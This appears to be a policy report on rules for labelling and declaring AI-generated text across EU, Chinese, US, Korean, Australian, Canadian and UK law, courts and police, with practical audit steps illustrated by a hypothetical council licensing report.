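Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave companies whose generative systems were already on the market four more months to start marking their output, but gave publishers no extra time. The companies' extension ended on 2 December, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

Companies do not have to mark text that their systems generated before 2 August. But the European Commission says that an organisation that publishes such text on or after that date must label it. The licensing officer copied her sentence in May 2026, when no EU duty to mark it existed. A council in the EU that published her report in September could still have had to label it.

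For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts in the table, and for EU institutions it is €750,000. Under the AI Act, each country decides to what extent its own public authorities, such as councils, can be fined.

### Whether the search company has to mark the sentence

The Ropery is in England, where the AI Act does not normally apply. The Act can bind an organisation outside the EU if it foresees people in the EU using its AI output, but a report about one English nightclub is very unlikely to be meant for them. Suppose instead that the council is in Ireland and that the officer runs her search on 3 December 2026.

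Google would then have to mark the AI Overview, because the European Commission lists AI-generated summaries among the outputs that need marking. The Commission would also be responsible for enforcing this, since the European Union has put it in charge of supervising AI built into very large search engines.

Under the code of practice, companies should generally mark content with both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark is enough. The European Commission requires a watermark on free-form text of more than 200 tokens and exempts "very short text".

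The officer's sentence is far shorter than that. If it were the whole Overview, Google could follow the code without marking it. A longer Overview would need a watermark, but one sentence copied from it would contain too little of the watermark for a reliable test. The law allows this because it requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

When an assistant produces a complete file in a format that can hold metadata, the code requires the metadata to include a signed record that AI generated the content, in addition to the watermark. A colleague could find the record in that file, but not in a report that quoted a paragraph from it.

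Even if a mark survived, the councillors probably couldn't check it. Article 50 requires companies to make detection available to the people who see the content, but the code lets them restrict watermark detection in free-form text to verified experts, because the results are less reliable than for other media. PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, also describes this restriction in its summary of the code.

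A more basic problem with machine-readable marks is that they inform only people who check for them. Article 50 requires that people receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone who wants to verify a text opens a detection tool. A councillor with no reason to suspect the sentence would not open one.

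### Whether the council has to tell its readers

A council has a duty to label AI text only if it is a deployer. According to the European Commission, a deployer decides what to use an AI system for and how to use it, and employees act on their employer's behalf. A council that gives its staff Copilot and lets them draft reports with it clearly fits this description, but it is unclear whether a council becomes a deployer when an employee's search returns an AI summary.

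The officer, however, only typed a question into a search engine, which displayed generated text she had not asked for. The council could argue that it falls under the guidelines' exclusion for people who are merely "exposed to" AI content without having authority over the system's use. A regulator could answer that she searched as part of her job and chose to put the result in an official report. The regulator's argument seems stronger to the extent that the council controls how its staff do research, but a court could accept either.

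If the council is a deployer, the next condition is publication. The European Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. A committee report on the council's website meets that test, but the solicitor's internal briefing does not. Matters of public interest include public administration and public security, so a decision about a nightclub's licence should qualify. The council might object that the report is meant to advise councillors rather than to inform the public, but that argument would be weak if it puts reports online so that residents can follow its decisions.

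The human-review exception would not apply to the council's report, because nobody at the council checked the officer's sentence. The guidelines require someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. On this reading, the council would need to put a clear notice at the start of the report.

In practice the sentence probably wouldn't be labelled, because the officer believes she copied it from a newspaper. Nobody at the council knows there is anything to label. Authorities can consider whether a breach was negligent or intentional when they set a fine, but this does not help the people who have already read the report.

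A police report like the one from West Midlands would fall outside the duty because the safety advisory group that received it was small and closed, so the report had not been published when the group relied on it. A similar force in an EU country would not have had to label the report, and would not have needed the Act's exception for fighting crime. That exception applies only if a law explicitly authorises the use of AI without disclosure.

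The duty can also end when text moves to another organisation. A newspaper does not become a deployer by quoting a sentence from the council's report. The European Commission encourages those who pass on AI content to keep any marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to.

Work by contractors raises a similar difficulty. In the Commission's example, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. A ministry that publishes a consultant's report might not be a deployer either, and the consultant who used AI is not the publisher. Deloitte's report for the Australian government would be a harder case, because the department had licensed and hosted the tool.

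### Which editing counts as standard

The editing exception depends on what an AI feature does to the text, regardless of the product's name. The European Commission's examples cover much of ordinary office work.

| What the software does | Does the supplier have to mark the result? |
|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | No |
| Translates a document | No |
| Transcribes a conversation | No |
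| Summarises a text | Yes |
| Rewrites text in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning | Yes |

A supplier of meeting software may therefore have to mark some of its output but not all of it. It must mark the summary from which the clerk takes the line about "the club's history of violence", but not the transcript of the licensing committee's discussion.

The grammar add-in, whose suggestion made the assaults the reason for the licence review, is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, an edit that changes the meaning goes beyond standard editing. The supplier would have to recognise that this suggestion changed a fact, among thousands of similar ones that only remove spare words. Since the new sentence is as short as the old one, the code would probably excuse the supplier from watermarking it anyway.

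The editing exception applies only to the tool's supplier, not to publishers. The Commission exempts AI translations from marking, but it also gives a translation that a person has reviewed as an example of text that qualifies for the human-review exception. This implies a council might have to label a translation it published unchecked, even though the software's supplier did not have to mark it.

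### The case for the exceptions and the case against

Without the editing exception, nearly every office document would need a mark, because most people use a spelling or grammar checker. Readers could then learn almost nothing from a mark about who wrote the document.

The argument for the human-review exception is that a label adds little if someone competent has checked the text and will answer for it. British judges take a similar view of lawyers who use AI responsibly. The exception also gives institutions a reason to check facts. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, so requiring labels on checked text too would penalise careful organisations along with careless ones.

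The objection is that these exceptions, together with the limits on what counts as published, could exempt most office use. Emails, briefings and internal reports need no label because they are not published. When an institution does publish a document, someone has usually approved it, and it goes out in the institution's name. If institutions treat that routine approval as human review, they will label very little.

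The European Commission has tried to prevent this by insisting on fact-checking. It also says the exception lapses if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after final approval. Suppose a council's editor verifies a report and a colleague then asks Copilot to make it more readable. If Copilot rewrites it substantially, the council has to review it again or label it.

An outsider cannot tell whether an unlabelled report was written by a person, generated by AI and verified by an expert, or generated by AI without anyone noticing. The same uncertainty would apply to the flagged American newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues read. Very few disclosed AI use, but under the EU's rule many of the others could have been lawful if an editor had checked them.

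The exception for text reviewed by a human is still reasonable, because a label cannot replace checking. However, it makes the absence of a label poor evidence of how an institution wrote a document. The exception for editing is easier to defend for spelling checkers than for tools that rewrite whole sentences.

### China, California and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require a label that readers can see and another in the file's metadata. For text, an AI service can place the visible label at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle, or display it prominently around the text. The metadata label identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the service's name or code.

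The Chinese rules deal with copying more directly than the EU's. A service that must show a visible label must also include it in any file that users download, copy or export. This would help if the officer exported a whole answer, but not much if she copied one sentence from the middle of it.

If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the service may supply it, provided the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The service must keep a log of the request for at least six months, and an investigator could use that log to find out who received the unlabelled text.

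People who post AI content on an online platform must declare it, and the measures contain no general exception for text that a person has reviewed. Platforms must also check files for the metadata and warn readers about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. A Chinese public body that posted the Ropery report on social media would have to declare the AI text even if an expert had verified it. As in the EU, a body that didn't realise the text was AI-generated would not know to declare it, and the platform would find no metadata in pasted text.

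California's law does not cover the Ropery sentence. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but its duties to attach hidden information and to offer users a visible label apply only to images, video and audio. Google would have to mark a picture of the nightclub that its AI had generated, but not an Overview about it, and the law does not require a council that publishes either one to label it. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date from January to August 2026 without extending these duties to text.

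South Korea's AI Basic Act includes writing in its definition of generative AI. Companies that offer generative products must tell users in advance that the products use AI, and must indicate that the output is AI-generated. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The Act binds companies that provide AI products and services, not customers who only use them. A search company would have to tell a council officer that a summary came from AI, but the Act would not require the council to tell its readers.

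## Declarations of AI use in court papers, police reports and government documents

Court filings and police reports go mainly to judges and lawyers rather than the public. Rules separate from the labelling laws require the people who write or sign them to declare whether AI contributed.

Some of these rules require a declaration only when someone has used AI. Others require the author to state that nobody did, which is riskier for people who don't recognise AI. Suppose a neighbour sues the Ropery over trouble outside the club, and the licensing officer repeats her own sentence about the two assaults in a witness statement, still believing it came from a newspaper. She would break the first kind of rule by not mentioning AI, while the second kind would lead her to sign a mistaken statement that nobody had used it.

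### New York's separate rules

In November 2025, New York courts had no common rule on declaring AI use, so lawyers had to check what each judge wanted. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) summarises ten sets of rules from state and federal courts there. Two only restate lawyers' existing duties. The other eight require some declaration or certificate, but they differ on what triggers it.

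Magistrate Judge Arlene Lindsay requires disclosure from anyone who has used "AI" to prepare a filing, which, read literally, could include a spellchecker. Justice Grace Hanlon's rule covers only generative AI, which she defines as AI that can produce new content "in response to a submitted prompt (such as a query)". A Google search is a query, so an AI Overview fits her definition. A grammar add-in fits less clearly, because it suggests new sentences without a prompt.

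Judge Vernon Broderick requires lawyers to disclose any generative tool they used in preparing a document. If the tool helped with the drafting, they must also certify that they checked its output. Using it only for research doesn't require certification, which is odd because false citations often enter a brief through research. A lawyer who finds a case in an Overview and types its name into her brief could argue that the AI did no drafting.

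Justices Nancy Bannon and Aaron Maslow require a certificate with every motion. It must state either that nobody used a generative program to draft the papers, or that someone did and a lawyer or self-represented party checked the text. If a program was used, the certificate must also name it and identify the passages it drafted. Edward Quesada, the California lawyer who said he hadn't known that Google had an AI feature, would presumably have certified in good faith that he hadn't used one.

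### Search engines in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales, Australia, issued a practice note on generative AI in January 2025. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (Preston, 2025) sets out a version for the state's Land and Environment Court. That version exempts search engines such as Google if they produce a list of websites, but not if they produce "an apparently personalised textual answer in response to a specific prompt".

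A single results page can therefore include both exempt and non-exempt material. The licensing officer has used an exempt search engine if she opens the newspaper's link and quotes the article, but she has used generative AI if she copies the Overview above that link. The distinction is sensible, but it helps only people who know which part of the page they copied from.

Spelling and grammar tools are exempt if they "merely" correct the text and do not generate substantive content. Transcription and translation are exempt on the same condition. But nobody may use generative AI to alter, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's written evidence. The Ropery add-in's edit changed what the sentence claimed, so the same edit to an affidavit (a sworn written statement) would break this rule.

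The practice note also exempts legal research software that uses AI to search legislation, judgments or legal books, but it lists Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel as examples of generative AI. According to the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*, Westlaw and Lexis have both added AI-enhanced search. A lawyer may have to work out which function of a product gave her an answer, because the product's name alone doesn't show whether the exemption applies.

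The consequences depend on the document:

- An affidavit or witness statement must disclose that generative AI was *not* used to generate its content.
- Lawyers may use AI to prepare written arguments, but must then verify in the text that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. They can't rely on another AI tool alone for the check.
- Experts need the court's permission to draft any of a report with AI. They must then identify the program, its version and the parts it helped to prepare, and normally attach a record of how they used it, including any prompts.

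An expert who had copied an Overview by mistake could not supply that record.

In November 2025 the chief justice of New South Wales invited lawyers to comment on the Supreme Court's note (Bell, 2025). The Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed the note in May 2026.

### Canada's co-author test

The Federal Court of Canada, which hears immigration cases and challenges to federal decisions, among other matters, has required declarations of AI use since December 2023. Its current notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), applies when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". The declaration goes in the first paragraph and can be a single sentence identifying the paragraphs that contain AI-generated content. The court's AI page, updated in September 2025, still refers readers to this notice.

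The notice covers text that AI provided directly, "whether or not it was inserted from an external source", so it applies to a paragraph that an assistant writes inside Word as well as to AI text pasted from a website. No declaration is needed if AI only suggests changes to a person's text, which the person can then consider and "manually implement".

It is unclear whether clicking a button counts as implementing a change manually. The licensing officer clicked to accept the add-in's sentence. If she had retyped it instead, she would have a better argument for the exemption, even though the words in her report would be the same.

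*Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Alan Diner, one of the court's judges, explained the notice. Diner suggested that people ask themselves whether AI was doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a colleague. He called copying and pasting AI content into a submission a "classic example" of use that needs a declaration. He also said that people need not declare grammar checkers, even when they use them to simplify text. The Ropery sentence would therefore need a declaration when the officer pastes it from the Overview, but not because of the later edit.

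Under his explanation, someone who asks generative AI for the leading cases has to declare it, even after confirming that every case exists. AI translation also needs a declaration, but New South Wales exempts it, so a lawyer who works in both places can't rely on a general sense of what counts as minor help.

### The 2026 proposals for England and Wales

In February 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, began consulting on the subject. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), set aside "administrative uses" such as correcting spelling or grammar, transcribing speech and formatting. The working group disagreed about legal research software. It proposed that lawyers declare in witness statements for trial that AI had not generated the content, including by "rephrasing the witness's evidence".

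The final report, published in October, changed the test. Witnesses would declare that they had not used an AI tool that "generated or influenced its substantive content", according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The working group stressed that the result matters, not which tool produced it.

This rule works well for built-in AI because nobody has to decide whether Google is a search engine or a writing tool. The Overview and the grammar add-in both affected the substance of the Ropery sentence, so the rule would apply to both. It would not apply to an add-in that only removed spare words.

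However, "influenced" is a broad word. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that it could cover even routine preparation and research. For example, a doorman at the Ropery who can't remember the date of an assault might search for it, read an AI Overview and then feel sure it happened in March. AI would have influenced his statement even if he wrote every word himself. This effect on his memory is arguably more serious than AI rewriting a sentence, but he is unlikely to think of it when he signs a declaration about tools.

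Expert witnesses would make a different declaration. They could use AI, but would have to give enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence. The interim report cited a survey of 525 experts, 20% of whom said they had used AI in that role. In November 2026, soon after the final report came out, a UK judge told expert witnesses to be transparent about using AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

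The council did not recommend a general declaration for lawyers' own arguments. It also rejected a general requirement to name AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The committee that writes the civil courts' rules would have to put the council's recommendations into effect.

### Whether declarations help

Opponents of declarations point out that lawyers are already responsible for what they file. Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, saw no convincing reason for Canada's rule where a person has properly verified the content. The Civil Justice Council took a similar view of legal arguments that name the lawyer responsible. It feared that declarations would cause more questions and delays, and that naming an AI tool might appear to shift responsibility to the tool.

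Declarations may also be unworkable. In a report published by Michigan Courts (2024), a co-chair of the working group behind it was sceptical of them because they are hard to enforce and many legal tools already contain generative AI. In its interim report, the Civil Justice Council likewise expected that it would become difficult to tell when and how lawyers had used AI.

Paul Crampton, then chief justice of Canada's Federal Court, gave the main reply in an interview with Schmitz (2025), published as *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. He said a declaration lets the other side know to pay closer attention to citations and evidence. Diner likewise hoped that opposing lawyers would do most of the checking, but they don't always do it unprompted. For example, the government's lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* did not point out the fake cases.

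The objection about professional duties also fails for people who represent themselves, because they have no such duties. The Canadian court applied its notice to everyone partly because it thought putting extra duties only on self-represented people would be unfair. The Civil Justice Council left them out of its review but recommended urgent work on guidance for them.

Few people have complied with the Canadian rule. By November 2024, almost a year after the first notice, the court had received two declarations. It expected 24,000 cases that year, and Diner was sure more than two involved AI. Nearly a year later, Crampton said very few lawyers were declaring AI use, although more than half the people at conferences raised their hands when someone asked who used it.

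The court had tried to encourage declarations by promising that a declaration alone would not count against anyone. That promise does not bind the opposing lawyer, and it can't stop a judge from privately trusting the document less. Later, in June 2025, the court warned that people who ignored the notice might have to pay costs or explain why they were not in contempt, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. The first lawyer to pay costs personally owed $100, after the court noticed two fake citations in his filing. According to a Federal Court of Canada decision in another case, a party who knew about the rule admitted using AI but had not filed a declaration.

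With only two declarations, the court had little chance to learn whether they prompt checking. Because declarations are so rare, readers can also infer almost nothing from the lack of one about whether AI wrote a Canadian filing. If nearly everyone complied, most filings would carry a one-line notice, and a busy lawyer might not be able to tell from it which ones to check.

A declaration is more useful if it requires work from the author. Judge John Cronan's rule in New York makes lawyers who have used AI describe in detail how they verified legal authorities and facts. A lawyer who verified nothing would find that description hard to write honestly. Naming the tool also helps, despite the Civil Justice Council's concern, because investigators who know which program produced a passage know whose logs to request.

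### Police reports from body-camera audio

A police report is often the first written account of an incident, and a prosecutor may use it to decide whether to charge someone. In 2024 Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras, introduced Draft One to write these reports. The program transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving gaps for details the officer has to supply. The officer then edits the draft, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's report system.

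Because the draft is based on audio, it can omit things nobody mentioned aloud. If an officer sees a man drop a knife and says nothing, the knife will not appear in the transcript. The model can also misinterpret the audio. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested AI report-writing software, it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

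An officer may overlook a mistake that is more plausible than the frog. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, criticised Draft One for not saving the original draft. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, nobody could compare the AI's version with the final report. An Axon product manager had said that the company deliberately didn't save the draft, to avoid creating more disclosure work for police and prosecutors.

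Camera footage can show that a police report is wrong, but not who introduced the mistake. If a report says that a suspect threatened an officer and the recording contains no threat, a defence lawyer will want to know whether the officer or the AI added it. Without the AI's draft, the officer can blame the software and nobody can check. Departments can reasonably point out that officers' own rough drafts often disappear too, and that the footage is better evidence of the incident than any draft.

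California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires officers who write a report wholly or partly with AI to disclose this in the report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it used.

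Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires police reports containing text from generative AI to carry a disclaimer, and each report's author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. The law does not require police to keep the first draft, so a Utah defendant can learn that a report contains AI-generated text but may not be able to find out which parts.

Lawmakers wrote both laws with report-writing programs in mind. California's definition of AI is broad enough that pasting a search summary into a report should count as AI use, and using a grammar tool that rewrites sentences might. The duty to keep a first draft is hard to apply to these tools, because a single copied sentence isn't really a draft of the report.

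### The immigration agent's use of ChatGPT

Officers can also use an ordinary chatbot that has none of Draft One's controls. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote, she described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for a use-of-force report. The agent gave it a brief sentence about the encounter and several images.

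A transcript at least contains what people said, but the agent gave ChatGPT only a sentence and pictures. ChatGPT therefore had to supply most of the account, including details that matter in judging whether force was justified, such as what the agent saw and the order of events.

Ellis wrote that, to the extent agents used ChatGPT for these reports, it further undermined their credibility and might explain why the reports did not match the footage. Her finding concerned one agent's conduct, and she did not establish how many reports involved ChatGPT or which errors came from it.

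The court learned that the agent had used ChatGPT only because a camera recorded it. The California and Utah laws would not have required the agent to disclose this, because they cover only state and local police and the agent was federal.

### Government lists and what they leave out

Governments also publish information about the AI they use, but usually by system rather than by document. US federal agencies compile yearly inventories of their AI uses. The Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law behind these inventories, defines AI systems to exclude any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation system.

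The exclusion made sense in 2022, when AI in a word processor mostly meant spelling suggestions and predicted words. Listing every copy of Word would have made it harder to find more important entries, such as software that helps decide benefit claims. But Word can now write whole reports. An agency may still choose to list Copilot separately, but a missing entry for Word doesn't mean that Word contains no generative AI.

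Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government bodies must publish records only for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. This may not cover an assistant that officials use to polish briefings. The requirement also does not apply to councils or police forces, so it would not have covered the licensing officer or West Midlands Police.

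Australian federal agencies publish transparency statements that describe in general terms how they use AI, but they do not have to list every use. In its 2024 policy, the government treated AI features in grammar checkers and internet searches as incidental use, and did not want them to distract agencies from riskier systems. Software of these two kinds produced the Ropery sentence.

All three approaches are reasonable ways to tell the public about important systems, but any of them becomes misleading if an official uses it to answer a question about a particular document. In the West Midlands case, for example, an accurate list of authorised AI tools could have had no entries.

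Even a list that includes every product can't show which one produced a particular sentence. An entry for a department that uses Copilot to draft documents could apply to thousands of files without identifying which ones contain Copilot's text. A yearly list can also become outdated, because a supplier may add a generative feature to a program that staff already use.

### Rules for four common tools

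The table compares the main rules on authors' declarations. "Meeting notes" includes any recording that software turns into writing. The entries for England and Wales describe the October 2026 proposal, and those for California follow the law's broad definition of AI.

| Tool | New South Wales affidavits | Canada's Federal Court | Witness statements in England and Wales | California police reports |
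|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | It must not generate the content, and the affidavit must say that it did not | Declare the paragraphs it generated | Declare that it did not generate or influence the substance | Declare it, name it and keep the first draft |
| Search summary | Same as for a chatbot; a plain list of links is exempt | Declare any text copied from it | Same as for a chatbot | Probably declare and name it; unclear what counts as a draft |
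| Grammar tool | Exempt for corrections, but it must not rephrase evidence | No declaration | Matters only if it affects the substance | Unclear, especially if it rewrites sentences |
| Meeting notes | A transcript is exempt; a summary must not supply the witness's evidence | Voice recognition is exempt; declare a generated summary | A plain transcript should be acceptable; a summary may influence the substance | Declare a generated narrative and keep the first draft |

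## How an institution can audit a record and answer a question about AI use

A person can sign an accurate declaration about AI only if they know which tools contributed to the document. An institution can make that possible by keeping some simple records as staff work and by checking documents before anyone has to answer for them. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List every product with a generative feature, including features that suppliers have switched on through updates.
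2. Decide which features staff may use, and for what.
3. Record the source of each fact while drafting.
4. Trace each factual claim to a document that a person has opened.
5. Check a random sample of finished records.
6. Preserve the evidence as soon as a question arises.
7. Correct the record and tell everyone who relied on it.

### Listing and approving features

A list of programs goes out of date quickly because suppliers add generative features to software that staff already use. In August 2026, Google extended Gemini in Google Classroom, its program for managing schoolwork, to users of all ages (Google, 2026). It scheduled the web version to appear within three days of 10 August and the mobile version to follow a week later. A school that finished its list in July would have had to revise it within weeks.

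For each feature, the list should include the dates when staff could use it, who had access and where to find any log. The dates matter because most questions are about existing documents. In the Ropery example, the council would need to list Google Search, the grammar add-in and the meeting software as well as Copilot. Its IT department can find many features in licences and settings, but it should also ask staff what they see on their screens, since they may have installed browser extensions themselves.

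Rules about what staff do with generated text are easier to follow than a ban on "using AI". Anyone who searches Google may see an AI Overview, so the licensing officer couldn't be sure whether reading one broke such a ban. The council could instead let staff use search summaries to find pages but forbid them to copy or cite the summaries.

As the West Midlands case showed, a list of approved tools is not evidence of what staff actually used.

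### Tracing claims to their sources

While drafting, the officer should note a link or file name beside each fact and save any generated text she relies on. Someone else should then open each source and compare it with the report. The table shows this comparison for the Ropery sentence after the add-in edited it: "Two serious assaults at the Ropery in 2023 led police to seek a review of its licence."

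| Claim | Document the checker opens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two serious assaults took place at the Ropery in 2023 | The newspaper article | Wrong: one of them happened at a taxi rank down the road |
| Police sought a review of the club's licence | The council's page about the review | Wrong: the review concerned a different club with a similar name |
| The assaults led to the request | None | Unsupported: the add-in introduced this connection |

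The checker can find all three problems without knowing that AI was involved. She would still need the police incident logs and the council's case files to find out what the report should say.

A manager shouldn't just ask staff whether they check their sources. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time. But in the browsing records Pew studied, people rarely opened an Overview's sources. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is a good reason to ask for the documents themselves.

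An institution with too many reports to check can check a random sample. If 5% of a council's reports contain an unsupported claim, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one such report, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If the checkers find no unsupported claims in 60 reports, the council can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of its reports contain one, provided the checkers would have noticed it. Any particular report outside the sample could still contain an unsupported claim.

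### Preserving evidence and correcting the record

Suppose a councillor questions the Ropery sentence in June 2026, a month after the officer wrote it. Before interviewing anyone, the council should suspend automatic deletion of its logs and stored prompts, and copy the original Word file with its earlier versions. It should also ask the officer to keep her browser history, and delay any planned replacement of her laptop. These steps take little effort, and the council can reverse them if the question has a simple answer.

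If the sentence is wrong, the council has to correct it everywhere it was repeated. False statements can spread widely. The Home Affairs Committee found, for example, that senior West Midlands officers had repeated inaccurate claims from a Copilot query in meetings of the safety advisory group and in evidence to MPs. The Ropery sentence reached the solicitor's briefing and influenced the council committee's discussion, so the council should notify the solicitor, the councillors and the nightclub, whose application the sentence may have harmed. If the councillors have already refused the later closing time, the council will need legal advice on whether to reconsider.

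The minutes are harder to correct, because "Members noted the club's history of violence" is a fair account of what people said. Rewriting the line would make the minutes less accurate. The clerk could add a dated note explaining that the discussion relied on a false statement in the licensing report.

The correction should explain that the sentence came from an AI Overview and that a grammar tool then changed its meaning. If the council called it a "drafting error", colleagues wouldn't know to look for other sentences from the same Overview.

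### How to ask about AI use

It is better to start by asking "Where did you read this? Please show me the page" than "Did you use AI?", because people disagree about what counts as AI and the answer covers only the person who gives it. If asked for the page, the officer would open the newspaper article, find only one assault at the club, and perhaps remember the summary she had seen above the link.

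The council can then send a more specific question to everyone who worked on the report:

> Did any facts or wording in the Ropery licensing report, or in your own work based on it, come from:
>
> - a summary or answer on a search page, even if you also opened the links;
> - a tool that suggested, rewrote, summarised or translated text, including a grammar checker or a feature in Word or email;
> - automatic notes or a summary of a meeting or call;
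> - a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, on a work device or your own;
> - a draft, briefing or research that someone else gave you?
>
> Please mark the passages and send us anything you saved. If you can't remember, or don't know how someone else produced their part, please say so.

The officer would answer yes to the first two items. The solicitor, who quoted the officer's report, would answer yes to the last item and name the report. The clerk would mention the meeting software.

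Asking everyone matters because two people may have researched the same fact in different ways, as happened with the invented football match in the West Midlands. Asking everyone also makes the question feel less like an accusation, which may help staff who expect to lose trust if they admit using AI. Managers shouldn't promise that nobody will face discipline unless they have the authority to keep that promise.

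The question should also name the document. Ropes & Gray describes a New York case in which the court asked the parties for a short declaration identifying any filings they had prepared with generative AI. The court's rule on AI had taken effect only on 29 October 2025. Checking a list of filings is easier than remembering every use of AI during a lawsuit, but the answer still depends on whether the party recognises generative AI.

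### Three kinds of answer

An institution that has to answer before its inquiry is complete should distinguish between three statements.

| Answer | What it means | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| "AI was not used" | No generative tool contributed facts or wording | A known human source for every passage, answers from all contributors, and no unexplained gaps in the relevant logs |
| "We found no evidence of use" | Specific checks found nothing | A list of the people, logs, dates and files checked, and of what the checks could not cover |
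| "We have not checked" | The institution does not yet know | None, but the answer should include a date for a fuller reply |

An institution can rarely prove the first statement for a long report, but it may be able to for a single paragraph, for example if an officer's handwritten notes from a site visit contain the same words. Whoever answers should also define the term. "No generative tool wrote or changed this paragraph" is easier to check than "We do not use AI".

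On the day the councillor asks about the Ropery sentence, the council could reply: "We have not checked yet. We have preserved the files and will reply by 19 June." If it then searches its Copilot logs and finds nothing, it could write: "We found no Copilot activity by the report's author in May. These logs do not cover Google searches or grammar add-ins, and we have not yet interviewed her." After the interview, the correct answer would be "yes", with an explanation of where the sentence came from and what was wrong with it.

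A council that tells a councillor or an MP that nobody has checked will not have to retract that answer, though giving it can be embarrassing and a critic may call it evasive. Guildford told MPs that his force had "got to the bottom of" the false match when he knew only about the Google search. Others in the force already knew about Copilot. He could have told the MPs about the Google search and added that the force had not yet confirmed whether anyone had used another tool.

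### Switching features off

Some institutions would rather remove generative features than rely on staff to recognise them. Administrators can control many of Copilot's settings, but AI Overviews are harder to remove. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, says in *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* that neither administrators nor users can turn off the AI in Google Search.

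Administrators can turn off Google's "Search and Assistant" service. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, people can still get AI Overviews when the service is off, but Google does not save information from their searches to their accounts. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* tells schools to use the same switch to control search history. If a council turned the service off after the Ropery incident, its staff could still get AI Overviews, and the council would lose a possible record of their future searches.

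The Los Angeles Unified School District banned students from using generative AI on school devices in September 2026, as part of a one-year moratorium. ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026) reports that Google announced in early November that it would turn off Gemini and its search tools by default for schools and let administrators turn each one on, but it did not offer search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students whose schools banned AI would have no access to search.

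*How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that, at a meeting on Friday 13 November, a Los Angeles school board member accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage". By the following Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from Google searches on the district's devices. The district called the suspension temporary. It probably used another company's software to hide the summaries, but the published reports do not explain how the block works. Fairfax County, Virginia, has reportedly developed its own browser plug-ins to do the same.

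The Los Angeles block applies only to district-issued devices, so a student can still see an Overview on a personal phone. Software that hides part of Google's page may also stop working when Google redesigns the page. A council considering a similar block would have to test it regularly and check what other search engines display.

The council should also record the dates when the block was working. Without those dates, it could not later establish whether an officer could have seen an Overview on a particular day. The Los Angeles district made no public announcement, and campaigners confirmed the change by asking parents for videos of their children's laptop screens.

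The district wanted to protect students, but a block on search summaries could also be worthwhile for officials if it is cheap and reliable, because these summaries are among the kinds of generated text that people are least likely to recognise. A block would have kept the false sentence off the licensing officer's screen, but it would not have stopped her from asking a chatbot on her phone, so the council still couldn't use it as proof that nobody had used AI.

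### Evidence on which controls work

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), the largest study of disclosure rules in this report, examined 5,114 academic journals. About 70% had an AI policy, usually one that required authors to disclose AI use. The researchers estimated how much of the writing was AI-assisted from the wording of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. After ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted writing grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

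Few authors complied with the disclosure rules. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The rate was rising, but in the first quarter of 2025 there was only about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI. About two-thirds of the disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one. That suggests the policies made little difference, although some may have been too new to have much effect.

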